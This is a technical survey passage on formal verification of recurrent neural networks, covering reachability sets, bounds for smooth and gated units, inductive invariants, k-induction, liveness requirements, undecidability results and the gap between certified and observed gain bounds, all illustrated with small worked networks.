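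In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (2023), Tran, Choi and colleagues extended both the exact and approximate versions to recurrent networks. They reported that the exact version was 10 times faster than the best earlier methods and the approximate version was 100 to 5,000 times faster.

### Hybrid zonotopes for closed loops

The doubling of stars has an alternative, which is to store the on/off choices inside a single set. A hybrid zonotope has the form

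$$\{\, c + G\xi + H\beta \;:\; \xi_i \in [-1,1],\ \beta_j \in \{-1,1\},\ A\xi + B\beta = b \,\}.$$

The continuous coefficients $\xi$ give the set its width, and the binary coefficients $\beta$ let it consist of separate pieces. For example, $\xi + 3\beta$ describes the intervals from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. The four stars of network A after two steps become one hybrid zonotope with two binary coefficients.

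Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use these sets for a closed loop in which one recurrent ReLU network stands for the physical system and another for its controller. The output of each step is the input of the next, so the only uncertainty is the starting state. They work with the set of all pairs (starting state, state at step $t$). Intersecting this set with a region of starting states gives the states reachable from that region at step $t$. Intersecting it with an unsafe region gives the starting states that lead to that region at step $t$, and running the closed loop from any of them produces an unsafe sequence.

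The method avoids an unrolled copy of the network, but the problem still grows with $T$ because each unstable unit adds one binary coefficient, four continuous coefficients and three equations at every step. Checking whether a reachable set intersects the unsafe region requires solving an MILP for each step.

The researchers therefore let the user cap the number of binary coefficients. They compute the area of the triangle, $LM/2$, for each unstable unit at every step, keep the units with the largest areas exact and replace the rest with their triangles. In the three-step query on network B, the areas are 4.5, 9 and 13.5. A cap of two keeps steps 2 and 3 exact and shows that the last output is at most 3, which proves the limit of 4. A cap of one keeps only step 3 exact and gives an upper bound of 5, which is inconclusive. Raising the cap never makes the set larger, and with enough binary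 coefficients the set is exact. With fewer, an overlap with the unsafe region may be due to the triangles.

The main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers. A network with 4 units approximates the carts, and one with 8 units approximates the controller. The number of unstable units rose from 3 at step 2 to 5, 6 and 9 at steps 3 to 5, so nine binary coefficients gave exact sets for the whole horizon. The system is very small, and the result applies to the two trained networks, not to the carts and original controller they approximate.

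### Branch-and-bound in closed loops

The fastest verifiers for feed-forward networks compute linear bounds, split a problem in two when the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat this on many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) extended this method to control systems. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, can split a neuron of the controller into its on and off cases, or split the range of a physical quantity, such as a vehicle's heading, at any time step.

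The controllers in this work are feed-forward networks that compute an action from the current state of the physical system, so only the physical system carries information from step to step.

The tests used the 12 problems in the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose requirements hold and computed reachable sets for the four whose requirements fail. The next best tool handled eight of the 12 problems, and two MILP-based tools handled four each. On the problem of steering a simple car model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the two MILP-based tools took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

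The verifier never split a neuron on any of the 12 ARCH-COMP problems. Splitting the physical state always looked more useful, since the controllers were small and most of the error came from the physics. In the car problem, only 7 of the controller's 500 units were unstable on the first pass. A recurrent controller could fit the framework if its hidden state were treated as part of the physical state, but its ReLU units would then be inside the feedback loop and their errors would return at every step. The ARCH-COMP times are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the verifier would handle recurrent controllers.

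### Smooth activations

The two MILP tools in that comparison could not attempt eight of the 12 problems, seven of them because the controller used sigmoid or tanh units. These curves have no straight pieces, so no finite set of linear constraints reproduces them exactly. A verifier has to enclose them between lines, and it leaves a requirement undecided if the requirement holds by a margin smaller than the gap between those lines.

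*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* places the lines for the sigmoid according to which way the curve bends. Over positive inputs the curve is concave, so the straight line between its endpoints lies below it and a tangent lies above. Over negative inputs the curve is convex, so the positions are reversed. For inputs between 0 and 2, the line between the endpoints and the tangent at 1 are at most 0.047 apart. Splitting the range at 1 and drawing new lines for each half reduces this to about 0.012. Further splits narrow the gap but never close it, whereas a single split at 0 makes the bounds on a ReLU exact.

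Ranges that include both signs are harder to bound, because the curve bends one way and then the other. Lin and Hong split such ranges at 0, so that each half bends only one way. Splitting every range would take too long on a long sequence, so they rank the hidden states with SHAP, a method that divides a model's result among the factors that contributed to it, and split only at the most influential time steps, in temporal order. On CIFAR10 images and handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, they certified more inputs, and with larger margins, than the same kind of bounds without splitting. Running times differed clearly between ReLU and tanh networks.

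### LSTM and GRU units

Gated units multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An LSTM keeps a second memory, the cell state $c_t$, next to the hidden state. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, it computes

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are sigmoids of the previous hidden state and the new input, and the candidate $\tilde c_t$ is a tanh of the same two vectors. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* identifies the products $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and $\sigma(x)\,y$ as the main difficulty. Each product is a curved surface over two variables, so the verifier must bound it above and below with planes instead of lines.

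A small case shows the size of the error. Suppose a forget gate $s$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a cell value $y$ between −1 and 1. The standard linear bounds on the product $p = sy$, which use only these four limits, are

$$p \ge 0.4y - s + 0.4, \quad p \ge 0.6y + s - 0.6, \quad p \le 0.6y - s + 0.6, \quad p \le 0.4y + s - 0.4.$$

At $s = 0.5$ and $y = 0$ the true product is 0, but the bounds allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1. This error enters the cell state, and the next step's forget gate multiplies it. If the gate is at most 0.6, errors of 0.1 per step add up to no more than 0.25. If the gate lies between 0.8 and 1, as in a cell that remembers well, the bounds are just as loose, but the errors may add up almost in full.

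Star sets can enclose the same surfaces. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extended NNV in this direction and represented a whole input sequence, such as four features over four time steps, as one star.

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) has no separate cell state. It blends the old state with a candidate $\tilde h_t$:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

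A GRU blends $h_{t-1}$ and $\tilde h_t$ using two products. Since $1 - \sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$, these are of the same kinds as in the LSTM, and enclosures built for one network also work for the other. A GRU also has a product inside the tanh that computes $\tilde h_t$, so the error from enclosing that product passes through another curved function. The blend needs care too, because $z_t$ appears in both of its products. If $h_{t-1}$ and $\tilde h_t$ are both 1, the next state is 1 for any gate value. But if the gate lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives 0.4 to 0.6 for each product and 0.8 to 1.2 for their sum. Linear bounds in terms of $z_t$ avoid this loss because the two terms in $z_t$ cancel.

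## Proving a requirement for every sequence length by induction

The solver methods above add variables for every step, so no finite query of that kind covers all sequence lengths. Induction replaces the long query with short ones about one step of the network.

### Three checks on a single step

Take a set $S$ of hidden states. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, call such a set a safe inductive invariant if it passes three checks:

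$$\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & h_0 \in S,\\
\text{step:}\quad & h \in S \text{ and } u \text{ allowed} \;\Rightarrow\; f(h,u) \in S,\\
\text{requirement:}\quad & h \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the output } Ch + d \text{ is allowed.}
\end{aligned}$$

The first two checks are the definition of an invariant set, and the third covers every output, whatever the sequence length.

Each check is a small query. The start check is plain arithmetic if $h_0$ is a fixed vector. For the step check, a solver searches for a state $h$ in $S$ and an allowed input $u$ such that $f(h,u)$ lies outside $S$. Both $h$ and $u$ are ordinary inputs, so the query is about a feed-forward network with one layer of $n$ ReLU units, which the MILP encoding from the previous section handles. The requirement check uses only the output equation, which is linear for a simple recurrent network, so the query contains no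 ReLU units.

Suppose every output of network A must stay at or below 2.5. The interval $[0,2]$ is invariant, but a solver that accepts only $\le$ and $\ge$ has trouble confirming this, because the query for leaving the interval becomes $h' \ge 2$, where $h'$ is the next state. That query has the solution $h=2$, $u=1$, which lands on the edge of the interval without leaving it. The slightly larger interval $[0, 2.1]$ avoids the problem. The largest next state from it is $0.5 \times 2.1 + 1 = 2.05$, so neither the query $h' \ge 2.1$ nor the query for an output of 2.5 or more has a solution.

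### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

A control certificate leads to the same three checks. Let $V$ be a Lyapunov function and let $S$ be the level set of states with $V(h) \le c$. For a network without input, $V$ never increases, so every level set passes the step check. With input, only some values of $c$ work, because the input can push the state outward. For network A with $V(h) = h^2$ and inputs between −1 and 1, $c = 1$ fails because the state 1 and the input 1 lead to 1.5. A state of size at most $\sqrt c$ leads to one of size at most $0.5\sqrt c + 1$, which is no larger than $\sqrt c$ exactly when $c \ge 4$. The level set for $c = 4$ is the set $|h| \le 2$ found earlier from the matrix $P$, and the invariant ellipsoids are level sets of this kind in higher dimensions.

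Control theorists and program verifiers therefore both use an invariant set to prove safety over unlimited time, but they differ in how they prove that each step keeps the state inside the set. The control method proves this by algebra, for every activation function that satisfies the chosen quadratic constraints. The solver proves it for the actual ReLU network and accepts any set that linear constraints can describe.

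The difference in shape matters for the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h_{t-1} + u_t)$ with $|u_t| \le 1$. The interval $[0,1]$ passes the step check because the feedback can only lower the next state. No level set of $h^2$ passes, because such a set also contains the negative states on which the one-step certificate failed earlier.

### When the requirement is too weak to be its own invariant

The easiest candidate to try for $S$ is the requirement itself. It works for network A, because a state of at most 2.5 leads to one of at most 2.25. Hosseini and Lomuscio applied this idea to an agent whose environment must always stay in a region $C$. Their algorithm collects every action that the recurrent network can take after any sequence of observations from $C$. An MILP solver then checks whether each of those actions keeps the environment in $C$. If they all do, the requirement holds for unlimited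 time. Otherwise, the algorithm can't determine whether it holds.

The question often stays open because a requirement usually concerns the output and leaves part of the memory unconstrained. Network D, with two units, shows this:

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t-1} + 0.5\,u_t), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,p_{t-1}), \qquad |u_t| \le 1, \quad p_0 = q_0 = 0.$$

The output $p_t$ must stay at or below 1, and it does. Substituting the formula for $q$ gives $p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,p_{t-2} + 0.5\,u_t)$, so $p$ climbs towards 1 under inputs of 1 without reaching it. The set of states with $p \le 1$ still fails the step check because it includes the state $p = 0$, $q = 10$, from which the next $p$ is 10 even if the input is 0.

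A solver reports that state as a counterexample, but the counterexample refutes only the induction step, because network D never reaches $q = 10$. To use the result, an engineer has to find out why the network cannot reach the state and then put that reason into $S$.

If $p \le 1$, the next $q$ is at most $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Adding the condition $q \le 0.5$ gives a set that passes all three checks, since the next $p$ is then at most $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

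There is also a way to succeed without finding the extra condition. k-induction assumes the requirement at $k$ consecutive steps instead of one. It consists of a base case and a step case:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{base:}\quad & \text{from } h_0, \text{ the requirement holds at the first } k \text{ steps},\\
\text{step:}\quad & \text{for any } k \text{ consecutive states that meet the requirement, the next state meets it too.}
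\end{aligned}$$

For network D with $k = 2$, the base case holds because $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 \le 0.5$. In the step case, the solver considers every state at step $s$ for which $p_s \le 1$ and $p_{s+1} \le 1$. The bound $p_s \le 1$ implies $q_{s+1} \le 0.5$, which in turn implies $p_{s+2} \le 1$. The assumption $p_{s+1} \le 1$ rules out a state with $q_s = 10$, because $p_{s+1}$ would then be at least 9.5.

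| Attempt on network D | What the solver may assume | Largest next $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | $p \le 1$ | no limit | fails, for example at $q = 10$ |
| $k = 2$ | $p \le 1$ at two consecutive steps | 1 | proved |
| $k = 1$ with an added condition | $p \le 1$ and $q \le 0.5$ | 1 | proved |

The step case for a given $k$ contains $k$ copies of the network, so solving it takes as much computation as unrolling over $k$ steps, regardless of the sequence length that the proof covers. The starting state of the step case is arbitrary, so $q_s$, an input to the unit that computes $p_{s+1}$, has no upper limit. The big-M encoding needs one, and a crude invariant is enough to supply it. For network D, the conditions $0 \le p \le 10$ and $0 \le q \le 5$ pass the start and step checks, so the solver can add them as known facts.

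Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed the method for finite state machines, using a solver for formulas over true/false variables. On such machines, the method can be made complete by considering only runs that never visit a state twice. Such a run cannot be longer than the number of states, so for a large enough $k$ the step case has no counterexamples.

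The argument fails for a network with real-valued states, which can run forever without repeating a state. For example, the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_{t-1})$ with $h_0 = 0$ always stays at 0, so it meets the requirement $h_t \le 1$. But the $k$ consecutive states $2^{-(k-1)}, \dots, \tfrac12, 1$ are distinct and also meet the requirement, and the next state is 2, so the step case fails for every $k$. The set that contains only the state 0 passes all three checks. The failure of the step case is still a useful warning about this network, because a rounding error of one billionth in its state would grow past 1 within 30 steps.

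### A bound that grows with time

Instead of strengthening the requirement by hand, a program can fix the form of the invariant and search for its coefficients. Jacoby and colleagues bound each memory unit by a straight line in time. If $m_t$ is the value stored in memory when step $t$ begins, the template is

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \;\le\; m_t \;\le\; \alpha_u\,(t-1),$$

where the slopes $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$ are unknown. The factor is $t-1$ because the memory is still 0 when the first input arrives.

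The method turns the recurrent network into what they call a snapshot network, which describes one moment of the run. It replaces each memory unit by an ordinary input $m$ and adds one more input, $t$, for the time. Apart from that extra input, the snapshot network is as large as the original. The solver, Marabou, then answers two queries about it. For the upper bound on network B they are

$$\begin{aligned}
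\text{invariant:}\quad & |u| \le 3,\; m \le \alpha_u(t-1),\; \mathrm{ReLU}(m+u) > \alpha_u t,\\
\text{requirement:}\quad & |u| \le 3,\; m \le \alpha_u(t-1),\; 1 \le t \le 5,\; \mathrm{ReLU}(m+u) \ge 16.
\end{aligned}$$

If neither has a solution, every output in the first five steps stays below 16. The solver treats $t$ as a real number, so it also covers values such as $t = 2.5$. This can make a proof harder to obtain but cannot make it unsound.

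If the invariant query has a solution, the proposed line is too low, and the program raises the slope. If the requirement query has a solution, the line is valid but too high to prove the requirement, and the program lowers the slope. For a single unit, this is a binary search. Starting with slopes between −8 and 8, it runs as follows on network B.

| Slope tried | Largest next memory value, compared with the line | Largest output at step 5 | Next move |
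|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, above 0 | – | raise |
| 4 | $4t - 1$, below $4t$ | 19 | lower |
| 2 | $2t + 1$, above $2t$ | – | raise |
| 3 | $3t$, on the line | 15 | done |

Any slope from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 would have worked, since the largest output at step 5 is $4\alpha_u + 3$.

Several units in one layer make the search harder, because each line depends on the others. In one of the examples that Jacoby and colleagues give, the next value of one unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - u)$ with $|u| \le 3$. Suppose the lines have slopes $a_1$ and $a_2$. The next value can then be as large as $(a_1 + a_2)(t-1) + 3$, and it stays below $a_1 t$ only if

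$$a_1 \ge 3 + a_2\,(t-1).$$

With $a_2 = 2$, a slope of 7 is enough for three steps, but 20 steps need a slope of 41. Raising one slope can therefore invalidate another. The program uses an MILP solver to look for slopes that satisfy all these conditions and keep the gap between the upper and lower lines small. If the lines do not prove the requirement, the program forces tighter ones and tries again.

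Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. Every network chose among 20 speakers and had one or two recurrent layers, with 2, 4 or 8 memory units per layer, followed by five layers without memory. For each of 25 voice inputs, held constant over time, and each length from 2 to 20, the program tried to prove that changing each input number by up to 0.01 could not make the runner-up speaker score higher than the winner at the last step. It proved 67% of these 2,850 queries ($6 \times 25 \times 19$). The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. Checking candidate invariants took 85% of the total time.

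Each query compared the winner only with the runner-up, so a proof does not rule out a third speaker overtaking both. The method therefore established full robustness in at most 67% of cases. The share of proofs fell with sequence length. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the template, whose lines keep spreading while the real memory values usually do not.

Jacoby and colleagues compared speed on a separate, smaller network that the older unrolling tool could handle. On a sequence of 180 steps, the invariant method finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. Both tools proved every query in the side-by-side runs on this network, so the comparison measures the method's speed only on requirements that can be proved with a straight-line invariant.

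The method still takes a maximum length. The time input needs an upper limit, and the MILP that selects the slopes contains constraints for every step up to that limit. On network A the template could not do without one. At the first step the state can reach 1, so the slope must be at least 1, and with slope 1 the bound on the output at step $t$ is

$$0.5\,(t-1) + 1 = \frac{t+1}{2}.$$

This proves the limit of 2.5 for four steps. At step 20 the bound is 10.5, while the true state is below 2. Adding a constant to the template would allow the bound $m \le 2$, which one step of network A preserves. This bound does not depend on $t$, so the proof would cover every sequence length. The two queries would stay the same, and Jacoby and colleagues note that the construction allows richer templates than the straight lines they chose.

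### Growing a set until it closes

Another method derives the shape of the set from the network. Zhang and colleagues start from a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, and compute its image under one step of the network. If the image lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. Otherwise they enlarge the polytope to include the image and repeat, giving up if it grows into the region of bad states.

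Starting from the state 0, the tightest enlargement for network A gives the intervals $[0,1]$, $[0,1.5]$, $[0,1.75]$ and so on. These approach $[0,2]$ but never reach it, so none contains its own image. Deliberately enlarging the interval further, which program verifiers call widening, ends the process. For example, the image of $[0,3]$ is $[0,2.5]$, which lies inside $[0,3]$, so the check passes. Enlarging too far would enter the bad region. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues keep the directions of the polytope's faces and move each face outward just far enough to include the image. This takes little computation, but it does not guarantee that the process ends.

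The network has seven neurons and imitates a decision-making experiment in which a person watches noisy moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. It runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the answer. The input limits differ between phases, so an invariant is valid only within one phase. The main requirement was that the network answer correctly whenever the dots consistently drift one way. Each method had 100 minutes for each of 30 input ranges.

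| Method | Input ranges settled, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Exact polytopes, with interval bounds where they suffice | 23 |
| The same, with merged polytopes and refinement | 25 |
| The same as the first row, with invariants | 27 |
| Exact star sets | 19 |
| Approximate star sets | 25 |

An invariant saves work because the program can stop propagating a polytope once it finds a closed, safe set around it. The invariant method failed on three ranges, where the number of polytope faces rose to about 100,000 within 15 steps. Star sets took half a second on each of those ranges. On a different requirement, about a single burst of contrary evidence, exact star sets settled 29 of 48 cases and the invariant method settled 23. A general-purpose model checker that works backwards from the bad states with exact arithmetic settled variants of the main requirement but needed more than 20 hours.

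### Minimal and maximal invariants

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* runs two searches side by side, one from the initial states and one from the set of all states. Both work on the combined state of the environment and the agent's memory.

The search for a minimal invariant computes the states reachable after 1, 2, 3 steps and so on, and stops when a new set adds nothing to the union of the earlier ones. That union is then the smallest invariant. In the two-input example from the previous section, where $z$ always stays at 0, the union stops growing after one step, so the calculation that proved the requirement for three steps also proves it for all lengths. Network A reaches new states at every step, so the search never stops.

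The search for a maximal invariant begins with every state the system could possibly be in and repeatedly applies the network. Suppose that the state of network A is known to lie between 0 and 10. One step later it lies between 0 and 6, and the following steps lower the limit to 4, 3 and 2.5. From step 4 onwards, every state is therefore at most 2.5, wherever the network started. The first few steps need separate checks from the actual initial state, which the search for a minimal invariant performs anyway. This search depends on a bounded set of possible states. If the state of network A could be any nonnegative number, so could the next one, and the images would never shrink. (In program verification a maximal invariant is usually the largest closed set inside the safe region, which is a different object.)

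Either search can also end with a violation, if a state reachable from the start breaks the requirement. This conclusion is valid only when the program computes the reachable sets exactly. With interval bounds, the network may never reach the state that breaks the requirement, so the algorithm has to return "unknown".

The paper applied the two searches to Cart Pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole by pushing left or right. The pole's angle always had to stay within a limit, and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. The researchers trained three policies and tried four angle limits, from $\pi/40$ to $\pi/10$, with searches up to nine steps deep. The program proved that the policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units satisfied the requirement for all four limits, taking between 5 and 12 seconds per proof. It found that the policy with one layer of 16 units violated the requirement for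 all four, taking under three seconds each time. As with the lunar lander, the proofs concern a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion.

The results for the third policy, with 32 units, are inconsistent. For the strictest limit, $\pi/40$, the search found a minimal invariant after three steps, in 41 seconds. This also proves the looser limits, since an angle that never exceeds $\pi/40$ never exceeds them either. Yet the separate runs for $\pi/30$ and $\pi/10$ reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds, and the run for $\pi/20$ stopped at depth 8 after 7,571 seconds without an invariant. In the printed algorithm, a search that stops early without an invariant has found a violation, which would contradict the proof for $\pi/40$. The positive results for the two-layer policy do not depend on this row. In such a series, it is better to try the strictest limit first, because success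 there makes the other runs unnecessary.

### Requirements that something must happen

An invariant proves a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems* (Bourke, 2023) gives the example that "if heat is on, the temperature eventually exceeds 10" is a liveness property, while "exceeds 10 within 5 minutes" is a safety property. A finite run can violate the requirement with the deadline, but only an infinite run can violate the one without it, because after any finite time the temperature might still exceed 10 later.

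A lasso is a finite run that returns to a state it has already visited without the required event having happened. Repeating the inputs from the loop extends it to an infinite run in which the event never happens. Network A has the simplest lasso. Suppose its output must eventually reach 1. An input of 0 leaves state 0 unchanged, so the network can stay there indefinitely and the requirement fails.

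A lasso exists only if a run returns to exactly the same state, memory included, and many runs that violate a requirement never do. For example, the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h_{t-1} + 0.5)$ starts at 0, takes no input and passes through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. It violates the requirement that the state eventually reaches 1.5 or more, but no state repeats, so there is no lasso. The invariant $[0,1]$ refutes the requirement instead, because the state never leaves that interval.

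*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* identifies which techniques can settle which kinds of requirement over unlimited time. The table covers four of these kinds. "Release" means that one condition must hold up to and including the step at which another first becomes true, or forever if the other never does. A bounded search examines all runs of up to $k$ steps.

| Requirement without a deadline | Techniques that can prove it | Techniques that can refute it |
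|---|---|---|
| Always | invariant | bounded search |
| Eventually | bounded search | lasso, invariant |
| Until | bounded search | bounded search, lasso, invariant |
| Release | bounded search, invariant | bounded search, lasso |

Each technique settles some instances and returns "unknown" on others. For example, a bounded search can prove that every run eventually reaches a target if all runs reach it within $k$ steps. It can't refute that property, since a run that has missed the target for $k$ steps may still reach it later.

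The printed algorithm for lassos tests a weaker condition than the definition. It computes the set of states reachable after each number of steps without the good event, and reports a lasso when two of these sets overlap. An overlap shows only that some state can be reached at two different times, possibly by different runs. For example, take $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + 1)$, started anywhere between 0 and 1, with the requirement that $h$ eventually reach 10. Every run reaches 10 within ten steps. But the starting states fill $[0,1]$ and the states after one step fill $[1,2]$. Both sets contain 1, so the algorithm would declare the requirement false. A correct query would search for a single run whose states at two different steps are equal. The step-by-step MILP encoding can express this because it has variables for the state at every step.

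The paper tested the "eventually" requirement on the pendulum mentioned earlier, with a target height of at least $1-\epsilon$ for four values of $\epsilon$ from 0.15 to 0.01. The program searched up to 20 steps. Interval bounds alone settled none of the 12 cases. For a policy with 20 units, the MILP searches took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, three of the four searches ran out of time at 10,000 seconds. The policy with a single layer of 10 units performed worst. If the program used the overlap test as printed, any refutation among these results needs to be confirmed by replaying one run and checking that it returns to its earlier state.

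### Why no method settles every case

Temporal requirements over a bounded number of steps are decidable, like the simpler requirements for a fixed $T$. The same paper proves that over unlimited time they are undecidable in general. The proof constructs an environment that only returns the agent's last action as its next observation, so the closed loop is a recurrent network that runs on its own output. The requirement is that the first entry of the output eventually exceed a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. A procedure that could decide this requirement would also decide a question about recurrent networks that *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had shown to be undecidable.

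Chen and colleagues study networks with a single ReLU layer, rational weights and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities. Such networks are common in language processing. It is undecidable whether two of them compute the same function, and no algorithm can always find the string to which a given network assigns the highest weight.

The same limit applies to control methods. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999) prove that global asymptotic stability, meaning that the state settles to equilibrium from every starting point, is undecidable for saturated linear systems. Such a system multiplies its state by a matrix and clips each entry to a fixed range, so it is a recurrent network with a clipping activation and no input. They prove the same for continuous piecewise affine systems with three state variables, and a ReLU network with several layers per step can compute any such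 update. Adding constraints or a longer horizon to an SDP can certify more networks, but no such procedure can certify every stable network and reject every unstable one.

Chen and colleagues study networks whose string weights add up to 1. They show that an algorithm can find the highest-weighted string, but that its length can exceed any bound computed from the size of the network. Checking every string up to such a bound can therefore miss it. If the length is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem, the search always ends but is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

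## Finding out how much a bound overstates

Suppose a network needs an incremental gain below 3, and the best available certificate proves only that the gain is at most 5. Either some pair of input sequences produces outputs that differ by more than 3 times as much as the inputs do, or no such pair exists and the method is too weak to prove it. The certificate is consistent with both cases, so the next step is to run the network and search for such a pair.

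### A bracket around the true value

Let $\gamma^\star$ be the true $\ell_2$ gain of a network and $\bar\gamma$ the certified bound. Every run from the zero state with a nonzero input $u$ and output $y$ gives a lower bound:

$$\frac{\|y\|}{\|u\|} \;\le\; \gamma^\star \;\le\; \bar\gamma.$$

The true gain lies between the largest ratio seen in any run and the certified bound $\bar\gamma$, so the certificate overstates the gain by at most the factor between them. Suppose the gain must be at most $r$. If $\bar\gamma \le r$, the requirement holds. If some run has a ratio above $r$, the requirement is false, and that run's input is a counterexample. If $r$ lies between the two numbers, the question is open, and an engineer can either search harder for a bad input or try a stronger method. The same procedure works for an output limit, with the largest output seen in any allowed run as the lower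 number.

The upper and lower bounds must measure the same thing, over the same inputs and from the same starting states. The run that gives the lower bound can be shorter than the length the upper bound covers, but not longer. A run of 50 steps gives a valid lower bound for a gain that covers every length, but a solver's bound for 50 steps does not limit a run of 60.

A wide gap between the certified upper bound and the lower bound found by search can come from either bound. Network A has a gain of exactly 2, and the certificate computed earlier proves an upper bound of 2, so any gap in the next table comes from the search.

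| Input to network A | Ratio | The bound of 2 seems too high by up to |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence of 1 and −1, very long | 0.98 | 105% |
| A single 1, then zeros | 1.155 | 73% |
| 1 at each of 10 steps, output counted over those steps | 1.826 | 10% |
| 1 at each of 100 steps, output counted over those steps | 1.983 | 0.8% |

Random inputs rarely produce large states in network A, because every −1 resets the state to 0 and large states need long stretches of ones. A random sequence of 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, is all ones with probability $2^{-100}$. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints*, random sampling found the exact Lipschitz constant to four decimals on a network with only three inputs. Hashemi and colleagues report that sampling also worked well on a network with two inputs, but gets worse as networks become more complex. Recurrent networks can have far more inputs than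 these, since one that takes 40 numbers per step takes 800 over 20 steps.

Gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the ratio most, handles more dimensions. Revay and colleagues use it to search for two input sequences $u$ and $v$ that maximize

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\|S(u) - S(v)\|}{\|u - v\|},$$

where $S$ is the map from input sequence to output sequence. It can stop at a poor answer. For the plain gain of network A, a start with only negative inputs gives an output of 0, and small changes to the inputs leave it at 0, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Starting from pulses, constant inputs and alternating inputs as well as random ones reduces this risk. In a ReLU network without biases that starts at zero, doubling the input doubles the output, so for the plain gain only the shape of the input matters and the search can fix its size.

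### Network C

Network C is

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 \text{ any real number}.$$

This is the earlier network with feedback $-2h_{t-1}$, now without an input and with any starting state. A positive start such as 3 goes to 0 in one step, and a negative start such as −1 goes to 2 and then to 0. Every run therefore reaches 0 within two steps and stays there, so the network is very stable.

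A certificate that uses only slope constraints must still fail, as it did for the version with an input, because those constraints also allow the identity in place of ReLU, and with the identity the state doubles in size at every step.

A quadratic $V(h) = Ph^2$ fails for network C even with the exact ReLU, because $V$ rises on the step from −1 to 2. This rules out certificates of this form for every value of $P$, but it does not show that the network is unstable. The table shows which changes to the proof are enough.

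| Activations that the proof covers | Function $V$ | States covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with slope between 0 and 1 | any | all | impossible, because of the identity |
| ReLU | $Ph^2$, falling at every step | all | impossible, because −1 leads to 2 |
| ReLU | $Ph^2$, falling over every two steps | all | works |
| ReLU | $Ph^2$, falling at every step | $h \ge 0$ | works |

A function that counts negative states more heavily than positive ones also works at every step and for all states.

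A solver can unroll the same network for two steps in one small query and finds that $h_2 = 0$ for every start between −1 and 1. Multiplying a start by a positive number multiplies the whole run by that number, so $h_2 = 0$ for every start. Since 0 leads to 0, the state stays at 0 at every later step.

### Where a control certificate loses

The table for network C varies the class of activations, the form of $V$, and the set of states for which the proof must hold. The same three factors cause most of the overstatement on larger networks, and it is often possible to measure their effects separately.

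**A class of activations wider than the real one.** The benchmark with one ReLU and feedback of strength $\alpha$, from the 2024 stability paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, allows an exact comparison. After the first two steps, the value $v_t$ that enters its ReLU satisfies

$$v_t = 0.5\,v_{t-1} - 2\alpha\, w_{t-1} - 0.92\alpha\, w_{t-2}, \qquad w_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_t).$$

If $v_{t-1}$ is positive, then $w_{t-1} = v_{t-1}$ and the first two terms add up to $(0.5 - 2\alpha)\,v_{t-1}$. For $\alpha \ge 0.25$ this sum is zero or negative, so $v_t$ is too. The ReLU then stays off, and after one more step $v$ halves every time. For smaller $\alpha$, a positive $v$ at least halves at each step. The network is therefore stable for every $\alpha \ge 0$, so each finite limit in the next table comes from the method rather than the network.

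| What the proof uses | Largest $\alpha$ proved stable |
|---|---|
| The exact ReLU, by the argument above | no limit |
| ReLU constraints over 12 steps, quadratic $V$ | 181.5 |
| Slope constraints, Zames–Falb test | 1.087 |
| Slope constraints over 12 steps, quadratic $V$ | 0.89 |
| Slope constraints over one step, quadratic $V$ | 0.65 |

The Zames–Falb test, an established test for slope-restricted activations, links different time steps. It gives a value of 1.087, which Vahedi Noori and colleagues quote from an earlier comparison. This equals the limit set by the identity, which is itself a slope-restricted activation. A better proof can therefore raise the value from 0.65 to 1.087 while still covering every slope-restricted activation.

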